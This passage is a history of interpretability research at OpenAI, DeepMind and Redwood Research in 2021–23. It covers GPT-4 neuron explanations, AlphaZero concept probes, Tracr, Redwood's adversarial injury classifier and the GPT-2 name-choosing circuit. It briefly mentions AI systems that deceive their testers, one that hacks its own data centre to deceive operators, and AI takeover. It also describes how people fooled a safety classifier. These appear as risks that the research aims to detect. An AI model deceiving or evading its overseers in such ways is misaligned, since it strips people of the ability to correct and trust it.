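Clarity still had its name and a lead in March 2021. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) called Goh OpenAI's lead researcher on the project, and Kahn described him as the leader of the team interpreting CLIP. There is no public record of a lead between the last Circuits article, in April 2021, and the end of 2022.

There is equally little evidence from hiring. The August 2022 statement invites applications for general research posts, and no OpenAI advertisement for an interpretability team is known from 2021 or 2022. A later advertisement, OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability*, describes a dedicated team, but the known copy dates from 2025, so it can't establish that the team existed in 2022.

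Some people at OpenAI were involved in interpretability by late 2022. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, published that November, listed OpenAI among five organisations working on mechanistic interpretability and thanked William Saunders, an OpenAI researcher, for comments. In *William S's Shortform*, Saunders recalls joining the Alignment team in 2021 and working first on models that criticise other models. He then turned an idea of Cammarata's into a method for explaining a language model's internals, though he doesn't say when he switched.

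The public record does not show whether OpenAI had a standing interpretability team between April 2021 and the end of 2022. Researchers may have worked on the subject for much of that time without publishing. Work on the 2023 paper could well have begun in 2022, since its ten authors ran many experiments. But Bills and colleagues credit their co-authors Leo Gao and Jeff Wu with building the "initial core internal infrastructure for doing interpretability". Clarity's tools were for image models, so the new group apparently had to build much of what it needed for language models from scratch.

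### Using GPT-4 to explain neurons

On 9 May 2023, Bills and colleagues published a way to use one language model to explain the neurons of another. Cammarata had started the project by showing that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could produce simple explanations. Saunders devised the first method for testing them. The researchers repeated the three-step procedure for every neuron.

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives passages of text along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
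2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the description and some text, but not the real activations. It predicts how strongly a neuron that fits the description would fire at each token.
3. **Score.** The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is the correlation between the two, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds only to birds, but GPT-4 describes it as responding to animals. In the sentence "The owl ate a mouse", the neuron's real activations on the five words might be 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The simulation might predict 0, 8, 0, 0 and 8, because a mouse is also an animal. The score would be about 0.61. If the sentence were "The owl ate a seed", the simulation would predict 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the same mistaken description would get a perfect score. A score therefore depends heavily on which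 passages the researchers choose. Gao noticed during the project that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad.

The group applied the procedure to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. Clarity had covered about 3,000 neurons in InceptionV1 by hand. When OpenAI announced the new project, it placed the work under the third part of its alignment plan, automating alignment research. It hoped that explanations would improve as the models writing them became more capable, and the average score did rise with capability.

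The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI said that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4 did worse than the people OpenAI paid to write explanations for comparison, and the technique worked less well on larger models, which alignment researchers most need to understand.

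Part of the trouble may be that the method tries to explain individual neurons. By the time this paper came out, Anthropic's work on toy models had given researchers good reason to expect many neurons to respond to several unrelated features. Conjecture had pointed out in November 2022 that labelling such neurons automatically would produce labels with several meanings, which don't help much. OpenAI listed this among the limitations of its method, and Gao ran experiments to find directions across several neurons instead. Goh suggested changing the activation function of the model under study, much as Elhage and colleagues had done with SoLU, and retraining models with different activation functions did raise the scores.

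Even an accurate description of when a neuron fires doesn't explain what the neuron does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires at full stops, which might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter or might help it count sentences. The explanations also omitted how earlier parts of the network made the neuron fire, a central concern of the Circuits series.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put the published explanations through two stricter tests. The first checks whether a neuron fires for every piece of text that refers to the concept in its explanation and for no other text. The second intervenes on the neuron to find out whether the model uses it to process that concept. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied. These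 results are much more damaging than a low average score because they apply to the explanations that had seemed to work.

OpenAI had acknowledged that the method was an early step and a long way from detecting dishonesty in a model. It also released its code, the explanations and tools for viewing them, which made outside tests like these possible. The company continued the work after the paper, with Saunders managing a team of four that studied features in context. He resigned in February 2024. The team's work led to the release of an open-source tool called Transformer Debugger.

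By December of that year, *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), described the ten people who wrote the paper as the "departed but not forgotten" OpenAI interpretability team. That description doesn't fit one of them, Dan Mossing, who leads interpretability at OpenAI, according to his MATS profile, *Dan Mossing*. Interpretability research continued at OpenAI into late 2025.

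## DeepMind: one strand of a wider safety portfolio

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had owned since 2014, also treated interpretability as part of alignment research. Its Alignment team ran many small projects at once, whereas OpenAI's alignment plan centred on human feedback. One of the team's projects in 2022 was to develop tools for understanding large language models "along similar lines as Anthropic's work".

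DeepMind described the project in a post advertising jobs on that team and its sister team, Scalable Alignment. The post cites Chinchilla and Flamingo, which DeepMind announced in spring 2022, as examples of capable models, so its 31 May application deadline was probably in 2022.

### The case for a portfolio

DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams both worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The Alignment team looked for new approaches, and Scalable Alignment tried to make the most promising ones work on the strongest models available. The Alignment team judged from abstract arguments whether an approach might scale, so it could try ideas quickly. DeepMind acknowledged that this gave the team less useful feedback from real systems.

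The advertisement lists seven of the Alignment team's projects. Three were conceptual, including an assessment of arguments about how hard alignment is. The other four were experimental, and included the interpretability tools and a study of grokking, in which a network that already handles its training examples almost perfectly suddenly gets much better at new ones after further training. To start a project, a researcher had to persuade a manager that it would reduce existential risk about as much as anything else they could do, and then find enough willing collaborators.

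DeepMind admitted that the team's members had such different views of alignment that nobody would normally expect them to work together. A portfolio suits such a group because, if nobody knows which approach will succeed, a company can support several cheaply and later put more people on whichever does best.

Scalable Alignment had a more specific reason not to rely on interpretability alone. Its plan had three parts:

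1. **Help people supervise AI.** For example, two models might argue for different answers in front of a human judge.
2. **Make a model's explanations match its actual reasoning.** Interpretability was one possible way to do this.
3. **Search for failures that don't occur in normal use.**

DeepMind argued that none of these parts was enough alone. Without the second part, a model could choose an answer first and then invent a justification for it. But a full record of a model's reasoning might run to terabytes, so even someone who could read it would need help judging it. The first two parts together would still miss rare failures unless somebody looked for them. This is an equally good argument against relying only on interpretability and against neglecting it.

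The drawback of the Alignment team's system was that only people who chose interpretability worked on it. DeepMind advertised for research scientists and engineers in general, and many of the projects open to the Alignment team's new engineers used fairly small models. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, had a dedicated computing cluster and colleagues who built tools for them. DeepMind's two teams had roughly 20 to 25 full-time staff in 2022, working on many subjects. They were doing some mechanistic interpretability work that year but had not yet published it. The company's best-known interpretability study of the period was about chess and was done for other reasons.

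### Looking for chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with the expected result of the game. A search procedure uses the network to explore how the game could continue.

Researchers had already found human concepts inside image classifiers, but those networks had learned categories that people chose. AlphaZero offered a cleaner test of whether a network develops such concepts by itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* came out in November 2021, and McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) published the peer-reviewed version a year later. They studied AlphaZero's network without its search procedure.

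McGrath and colleagues mainly used probes, small models trained to predict a concept from the activations in one layer. Like a neuron, a probe adds up weighted activations and a constant, but it keeps negative totals. For a yes-or-no concept, it converts the total into a probability. Training changes the probe's weights and constant but not AlphaZero. The researchers also penalised large weights, which tended to make each probe rely on relatively few activations.

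The researchers defined a concept as any rule that turns a chess position into a number. One rule gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others covered whether the player could capture the opponent's queen and whether one of the player's pawns was pinned to the king. The researchers took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had already written formulas for features such as king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves.

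The positions came from 100,000 human games. For each numerical concept, McGrath and colleagues trained the probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They scored it by r², which measures how much better the probe does than always guessing the average. Suppose one side's lead in pawns is −1, 0 and 1 in three positions, and the probe predicts −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5, while guessing zero each time would give a total of 2, so

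r² = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75

A perfect probe would score 1.

The team repeated this for each concept at each of the network's 20 two-layer blocks, and for versions of the network from different points in a million-step training run. The results showed which concepts a probe could read at each stage of training and in each part of the network.

A probe might score highly by working out a simple concept directly from the board, so the team also trained probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. For many concepts, both sets of probes scored poorly, so the later high scores must have reflected what AlphaZero had learned. When the team gave the probes random labels, the scores were zero everywhere.

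For many concepts, accuracy stayed low throughout the network until about 32,000 steps, 3 per cent of the way through training. After that, it rose quickly over the early layers and usually levelled off by about the tenth. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network had computed these concepts by that layer, and that the later layers either selected a move or computed something that wasn't on their list.

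A few concepts became harder to detect in AlphaZero's activations as it improved. The activations matched Stockfish's formula for threats more closely at first and then less closely. After 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's count of the value of each side's pieces also became harder to predict from the later layers. AlphaZero may have developed better versions of these concepts, or it may have stored them in a form that the probes couldn't detect.

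McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of them the estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. The network's activations apparently reflected the coming capture, which Stockfish's formula did not account for.

AlphaZero plays so far above the level of an ordinary player that the team also needed an expert to judge its style. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and the world champion from 2000 to 2007, assessed how its play changed during training. The team also compared its openings with the historical record of human chess, and found that AlphaZero began with different openings and played a greater variety of moves.

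### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract a concept from a layer but, as with other concept testing, the network may not use that information. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that their method reveals correlation, not causation. To test for causation, a researcher would have to change the relevant activations and see whether AlphaZero chose a different move.

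An unsuccessful probe doesn't prove that a concept is absent either, since the network might represent it in a more complicated way. Researchers can also find only the concepts they think to look for. Compared with Anthropic's work on induction heads, the chess study covered far more concepts but explained much less about how the network computed any of them.

McGrath and colleagues presented the work mainly as science. They open the published article with Alan Turing's conjecture that a machine could teach itself chess, and ask whether AlphaZero's training can shed light on human progress in the game. Neither the abstract nor the introduction mentions catastrophic risk. The 2021 abstract did give a practical reason for the study: people will struggle to understand faithful explanations of a network's decisions if its concepts are nothing like theirs. The team came from DeepMind, Google Brain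 and elsewhere, and included Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive.

That reason also matters for safety. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, on the AI Alignment Forum, called the study a significant improvement in interpretability for this kind of system, but expressed doubt that the method would extend to subjects where nobody can write reliable formulas for the concepts. For example, a programmer can define a pinned pawn exactly but would find deception much harder to define.

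Later work partly answered this objection. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts without starting from human labels, and kept those that could be taught to another AI system and were not already present in human games. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, who published the work in a journal in 2025, tested four grandmasters on chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts. All four improved after studying examples. Four people is a very small sample, as the researchers acknowledged, and chess positions have clearer right answers than most questions about how a language model behaves.

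### Tracr: a transformer with a known answer

Researchers could not check their interpretations of AlphaZero against a known mechanism, and the same was true of almost every network they studied. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) offered a way to make networks whose mechanisms are known in advance. The paper came out in January, so much of the work must have taken place in 2022.

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, rather than into machine instructions, with no training. The programmer writes in RASP, a language that other researchers had designed to describe what transformers can compute. An instruction that acts on each position separately becomes a layer of neurons, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.

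In the paper's main example, the program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the compiled model works as follows:

| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Fourth letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | x | a | c | x |
| A layer of neurons marks each "x" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An attention head averages the marks so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the third letter, for instance, the head averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3. The model also has two layers that do nothing, because its design requires attention and neuron layers to alternate. If an interpretability method traced the counting to one of these idle layers, a researcher would know the method was wrong.

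The example also shows why a successful probe can mislead. Tracr reserves separate space in the residual stream for each piece of information, so the letter at each position stays readable in every layer. A probe for the letter "a" would score perfectly throughout, even though the program's output doesn't depend on whether a letter is "a" or "c".

Lindner and colleagues also used Tracr to study superposition. The compiled model stores its information in 14 dimensions, far more tidily than a trained network does. The team trained a table of weights to compress those dimensions into fewer, without changing the rest of the model, and found that six were enough to do the task about as well. In a version with eight, the information essential to the calculation mostly had its own dimensions, while the unneeded letters disappeared and the markers for each position in the text overlapped. This was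 consistent with what Elhage and colleagues had found in their toy models, but the Tracr model was a transformer that carries out an algorithm in several steps.

Compression caused a problem in a second program, which sorts numbers. The compressed model was almost always right, but its layers didn't match those of the original, so the researchers no longer had an exact answer key. The layers' similarity averaged about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original had a separate dimension for each place a number could move to, whereas the compressed model seems to have recorded the place as a single number.

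Each of these experiments took one to four hours on two ordinary processor cores. Tracr suited a portfolio of small projects because its experiments required neither a large model nor a team of engineers.

Tracr's main weakness was its lack of realism. Lindner and colleagues didn't expect anyone to compile a full language model, and they warned that a method that worked on compiled models might still fail on trained ones. They recommended treating Tracr as a minimum test. Other researchers soon used it to evaluate a method for finding circuits automatically. But by October 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) had reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that people had used Tracr less than the team had hoped, because its models were so different from trained ones. They said the team had known of this risk from the start.

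### From separate projects to a named team

No public record shows that DeepMind had a standing interpretability team in 2021 or 2022. It had an agenda of sorts in one line of a job advertisement, but no known interpretability lead or dedicated job openings. The earliest known reference to a named group dates from 4 February 2023, when Daniel Filan said on his AI risk podcast, AXRP (2023), that Neel Nanda would soon be joining "the language model interpretability team at DeepMind". Filan didn't say who led the group or how it related to the Alignment team. It probably formed around the end of 2022 or shortly before.

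Few people worked on more than one of the projects. The table compares the people behind Tracr with those who wrote the named team's first progress update, in April 2024. *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, by Nanda, Conmy and colleagues, lists that update and who wrote it.

| Person | Earlier work | Part in Tracr | Author of 2024 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom McGrath | First author of the chess study | Advised on research direction | No |
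| Vladimir Mikulik | Wrote a 2020 paper on trained agents with McGrath and others | Proposed the idea | No |
| David Lindner | Doctoral research at ETH Zurich | Led the project | No |
| János Kramár | Not known | Helped design it; worked on the theory | Yes |
| Tom Lieberum | Studied induction heads as a master's student | Thanked for discussions | Yes |
| Neel Nanda | Anthropic, then independent research | None | Yes |

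McGrath is the clearest link between the scientific work and the safety work. Synced's *Meet Tracr* (2023) credited the tool to ETH Zurich as well as DeepMind because of Lindner's background. Shah and colleagues later counted Tracr among the safety team's projects. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on safety at DeepMind, had also collaborated on early experiments with compiling RASP.

Nanda brought experience from outside DeepMind. He studied at Cambridge and did several research internships before joining Anthropic. After leaving, he did independent research and produced teaching materials for newcomers. With Lieberum and others, he studied grokking in a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They tested their explanation by replacing parts of the network with idealised versions. According to Lindner and colleagues, this could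 even improve the network's performance, which is strong evidence that the explanation was right.

On AXRP, Nanda said he found the work enjoyable and scientifically fascinating, but also thought it was important for safety. He wanted to be able to tell whether a future system behaved well because it was aligned or because it had learned to deceive the people testing it. He would call it reasonably useful if a large team could find signs of misalignment by studying one model for two years, though a method that took a day would be more valuable. He cared less about a general science of deep learning, which he suspected might increase the danger by helping companies build more powerful models.

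Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to do his own research, Wiblin recounts, but took over the mechanistic interpretability team when its lead stepped down. It is unclear when he did so. The listing for a September 2023 interview, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, superposition and grokking* (2023), describes him only as a researcher at Google DeepMind, which Google had formed that spring by merging DeepMind with Google Brain. He still led the team in 2026 and had by then also mentored about 50 researchers through MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*.

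By October 2024 mechanistic interpretability had its own subteam and had been one of the safety team's three "big bets" for about a year and a half. Its researchers had studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and learned a good deal about how it turns its answer to a multiple-choice question into the matching letter. They also tried to explain how neurons recall facts, but fell short of their main goal. They then focused on sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate overlapping features, and released a large set for outside researchers to use. They moved away from that work in 2025, when Nanda turned the team towards more practical safety problems.

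In the grokking project on the 2022 list, DeepMind's researchers explained why grokking happens and correctly predicted several new effects. They had hoped that understanding training better would also make AI safer, but Shah and colleagues reported that this had mostly not happened. The team decided not to invest further in this kind of research because it had more promising work to do.

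## Redwood Research: from adversarial training to interpretability and out again

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, took up interpretability in late 2021 and had largely abandoned it within two years. In that time its researchers published one of the most detailed explanations yet of how a language model does a task, and a general method for testing such explanations. They stopped partly because that method gave disappointing results.

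Redwood Research's founders did not set it up to do interpretability. Buck Shlegeris, one of its leaders, recalls in a podcast Redwood released in January 2026 that he and several colleagues dropped another project in mid-2021 to do experimental research on AI safety. They began by trying to train a classifier that would reliably catch descriptions of injury in machine-written stories.

### The injury classifier

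The idea came from Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language-model alignment team and by then ran the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit. Daniel Ziegler, who led Redwood's adversarial training team, explained the purpose to Filan in August 2022, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Even if developers could perfectly judge every action an AI system took in training, it might still do something disastrous once in use. Redwood treated injuries in fiction as a stand-in for such disasters. People can recognise an injury without special training, but nobody can write a formal rule that covers every case, and Ziegler expected real disasters to be similar.

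*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two parts. A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

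Redwood first trained the classifier on about 166,000 story snippets that contractors had labelled. It then used adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that fool a model and add them to its training data. Contractors wrote snippets with injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to make more examples. In the last round, contractors rewrote snippets with an editing tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's estimate and listed replacements that would lower it. The three rounds added almost 19,000 training examples.

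Redwood found that it could set the threshold very low. At about 0.2 per cent, the classifier rejected around a quarter of harmless sentences, but people liked the sentences that got through about as much as unfiltered ones. This made the system very accurate on ordinary text even before adversarial training:

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary test data | 2 | 2 |
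| Average time for a contractor to fool the classifier by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the editing tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The later failures also seemed milder. In a small sample, the worst example that fooled the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the final one showed a character's father in the afterlife without mentioning how he died. But the contractors used the kinds of attack that Redwood had already trained the classifier to resist, so the longer times didn't show that the classifier could resist other kinds.

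Redwood's first public report made the project sound more successful than it was. Several people objected, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder. In September 2022 Ziegler published a correction under the name dmz, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), in which he called the original tone "too positive". Redwood had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but it fell well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on ordinary text. After the paper came out, Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, spent about 40 minutes with the editing tool and got the classifier to accept a sentence in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier assigned it a 0.10 per cent probability of containing an injury.

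Ziegler suggested several reasons. The contractors had written mostly borderline injuries, so the classifier rarely trained on blatant ones. Redwood had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. He suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. He also thought the task was a poor choice, because a small model could fail by misunderstanding a sentence. The disasters that worried him most, such as an AI system hacking its own data centre to deceive its operators, would require great skill.

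According to Shlegeris, the whole technical staff, about six people at first, worked on the classifier for six months, and four of them stayed on to finish it. On Redwood Research's podcast, he attributes the tone of the first report to pressure to look competent while Redwood was competing with Anthropic for hires. He wishes they had started with a one-month project, because he thinks they were likely to handle their first machine-learning paper badly whatever the subject.

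### Why Redwood turned to interpretability

In late 2021, months before the correction, Redwood's leaders believed the classifier project had gone fairly well. They split the organisation in two, and one half continued adversarial training while the other began interpretability research.

On Redwood Research's podcast, Shlegeris gave several reasons for the decision. Anthropic had shared unpublished drafts of the work that became *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and the field looked promising. Christiano, whom Redwood's leaders consulted often, thought the plan was reasonable and suggested some first directions. Shlegeris also thought the work would suit him, because he considered himself better than many safety researchers at inventing mathematical concepts and thinking up experiments.

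He most regrets the last of these reasons. He now thinks that a talent for mathematical concepts is far from the most useful skill in this kind of research, and that it would have been better to list the basic experiments nobody had run and start with the easiest. Choosing interpretability also made little use of what he has come to see as Redwood's main strength, working out what to do when an AI company is moving fast and safety researchers have few resources. Ambitious interpretability research aims to understand models so well that nobody would have to make the compromises those conditions require.

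### How GPT-2 chooses a name

The interpretability results came out in 2022. Shlegeris had urged one group to find the biggest circuit ever, and in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported one with 26 attention heads. They found it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

The task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. The scores differed by an average of 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

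Wang and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. In the basic form, activation patching, a researcher runs the model first on the sentence about Mary and John, then on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Ben went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", where neither of the first two names is clearly the answer. The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces one head's activation with its activation from the second. If the difference in scores falls from 3.5 to 1.5, that head was probably carrying information the model needed to choose the right name. If it stays at 3.5, the head may not matter for this task.

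A change to an early head can affect the prediction by many routes, because later heads use its output. To separate these routes, Wang and colleagues developed a version called path patching, in which the replacement activation reaches only chosen parts of the model and everything else receives the original. They started with the heads that directly affected the prediction, found the heads that influenced those, and kept working backwards. The result was a circuit with seven classes of heads:

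| Class of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" into the position of the next word, "went" |
| Induction | At the second "John", use that information to signal that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", find the first one directly and record where it was |
| S-inhibition | At the end of the sentence, use these signals to steer the name movers away from "John" |
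| Name mover | Read the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Read names but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | Do the name movers' job if a researcher removes them |

In effect, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues also checked the roles of individual heads in other ways, such as calculating what each of the three name movers would output if it read only a single name. More than 95 per cent of the time, that name was among the five words whose scores the head raised most, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

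Anthropic's researchers had described induction heads as a way to continue a repeated phrase. In this circuit, the heads help mark the position of a repeated name, so a researcher who relied on the earlier description would have misunderstood their role.

More surprisingly, when the team removed all three name movers, the difference in scores fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 developed these backups because training randomly switched off parts of the network. Backup heads make experiments hard to interpret, because removing an important component may have almost no effect, and the altered model works differently from the one the researcher wanted to understand.

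### Testing whether the circuit was complete

To test the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The difference in scores fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87 per cent of the model's performance.

That figure sounds impressive, but a circuit can pass this test while leaving out much of what the model does. The team therefore also tested for completeness by removing the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the whole model:

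incompleteness = |circuit's score without K − model's score without K|

The score measures how much more strongly the right name is favored over the wrong one, on average. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, either of which produces a score of 3, and a researcher has found only one of them. The circuit and the model both score 3, so the explanation looks perfect. If the researcher then removes the known route from both, the circuit's score drops to 0 while the model still scores 3. The incompleteness is therefore 3, a sign that the circuit is missing part of the model's mechanism.

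The circuit did well when the team chose K, the set of heads to remove, at random or removed a whole class of heads. They then built up K one head at a time, searching for the set that produced the largest gap between the circuit and the model. The worst incompleteness was 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score of 3.56, so the circuit matched the model very poorly with those heads removed.

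Wang and colleagues compared this circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit's score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but it did worse when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Matching the model's overall performance is therefore weak evidence that a circuit explains it. They also tested whether the circuit contained heads it didn't need. Each head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of its original value under some conditions, though some changed it by little more than that.

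The team also used the circuit to predict when GPT-2 would fail. If the model rules out a name because it appears twice, repeating the right name should cause errors. They tested passages that introduced John and Mary, added a sentence about Mary's day, and stopped just before naming the person John gave a bottle of milk to. The model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing about the circuit.

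The researchers had also left the layers of neurons out of their explanation, and their tests showed that the model could not do the task when they removed all of those layers except the first. The study was still a big advance on earlier work on circuits in language models, because it traced a real model's behaviour from the names in the sentence to the prediction.

Other researchers kept using the indirect object identification task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* developed statistical tests for similar criteria and applied them to six published circuits. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task partly because researchers could compare new findings with what they already knew about the circuit. However, an AI system that has seen the circuit described might seem to discover it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces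 an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 names the circuit's main classes of heads but credits the work to Anthropic.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues pointed out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that researchers had no standard way to measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounted for. Their method, also set out in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, starts with a precise hypothesis about which part of a model computes what. A program then replaces every activation that could change without affecting the result according to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

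One of Redwood's examples is a model that receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second and part C is irrelevant. The first numbers in the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are both greater than 3, so A's activation on the second input should work as well as its activation on the first. B's activations can't be swapped this way, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

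The hypothesis would fail if A actually passed on the exact size of the first number and the rest of the model used it. Swapping a 5 for an 8 would then change the calculation, and the model's error would rise. Suppose the model's average error is normally 0.2, and it rises to 1.2 when the activations carry no useful information. If the error is 0.7 after all the swaps the hypothesis allows, the share of performance that survives is

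(1.2 − 0.7) / (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.5

The hypothesis accounts for half of what the model does, and the researcher has to look for the rest.

Earlier studies usually set unwanted activations to zero or to their average. Redwood Research argued that both can change the model in unintended ways, because later layers may receive values that would never normally occur, and an average removes the usual variation between inputs. Replacing the activation with one from another real input avoids much of this problem. The replacement is a value that part of the model actually produces, but it has no connection to the right answer for the current input.

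Causal scrubbing can reject a hypothesis but can't prove one. A vague hypothesis also permits few swaps, so it may get a good score while explaining little. Redwood first applied the method to two small transformers, one that checked whether brackets were balanced and one with induction heads. Even in these small models, its researchers had to refine their account of how the induction heads worked.

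### MLAB and REMIX

Redwood also ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which gave about 40 participants three weeks of intensive teaching in Berkeley in December 2021. Shlegeris modelled it on a programming course he had taken at 19, where students worked long hours together and helped each other when they got stuck. He said on Redwood Research's podcast that he wanted some participants to do safety research at Redwood and others to do it elsewhere or find other useful work.

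The bootcamp helped Redwood recruit. Ryan Greenblatt came to write teaching materials and help with classes, then became one of Redwood's main interpretability researchers. Shlegeris thinks perhaps a majority of the participants now work on AI safety, though he acknowledges many would have done so anyway. Redwood's programmes were also the largest source of hires for ARC Evals, a group, later to become METR, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

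Redwood Research ran REMIX, a month-long research programme, in the winter of 2022–23. Participants each tried to explain some behaviour of a transformer and used causal scrubbing to check their explanations. Redwood wrote on the programme's page that it might hire people who did valuable work, and that it wanted practice at running large research projects. It had previously doubted that inexperienced researchers working in parallel would produce reliable results, but now that it had a standard test for explanations, it expected to review their work much faster.

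The same page calls mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover. Its example is two models, one honest and one deceptive, that behave identically in training but that researchers might tell apart by looking inside them. According to Greenblatt, however, he and Shlegeris had already become much more pessimistic before REMIX began.

### Money and outside criticism

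By early 2023 Redwood had received just over $21 million, nearly all of it in two grants from Open Philanthropy. About a third went towards Constellation, an office it ran for several organisations, which left around $14 million for Redwood's own work. The FTX Future Fund had promised another $6.6 million, but Redwood never received it.

That spring, a group of outside critics argued that Redwood had produced too little for the money. Redwood had employed 6 to 15 researchers over the previous two years and had two papers accepted at major conferences, one on the classifier and one on indirect object identification. The critics were impressed by the second paper but thought it was no better than the grokking study, which Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had done mostly as independent researchers. They also questioned whether Open Philanthropy, which funded Redwood, could judge the work impartially,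 since one of its co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board.

The critics' other main complaint was that Redwood lacked experience. Its most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, and Shlegeris's background was mostly in software engineering and more theoretical safety research. The critics considered the classifier's failure "wholly unsurprising", since other researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to make image models robust with little success. They thought Redwood might have saved a lot of time with better reading and advice, and that many REMIX projects had failed for lack of supervision.

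Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood and co-written the indirect object identification paper, disagreed. He said anyone could tell a similar story about an ambitious project after it failed, and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought the classifier was a good problem that Redwood had handled badly, mainly by taking too long to see that its approach wouldn't work. He also rated Shlegeris as highly as a research scientist at a top university, although he thought him weaker at experimental work. Some of the critics revised their opinion of Shlegeris after reading this.

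Thomas replied for Redwood that he wasn't satisfied with its output either. He blamed the slow output partly on poor management and the organisation's structure, but he and his colleagues expected most of Redwood's value to come from later work. That is a reasonable defence of spending money to build an institution, but a much weaker defence of an interpretability programme that was about to end.

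### Why Redwood left

Shlegeris remembers that in December 2022, while the REMIX participants were away for a week, he seriously doubted whether mechanistic interpretability was worth so much effort. By then, he and his colleagues had applied causal scrubbing to several explanations that researchers had offered over the years. They had thought some of these were good, but he told Redwood Research's podcast that the scores were "pretty unimpressive".

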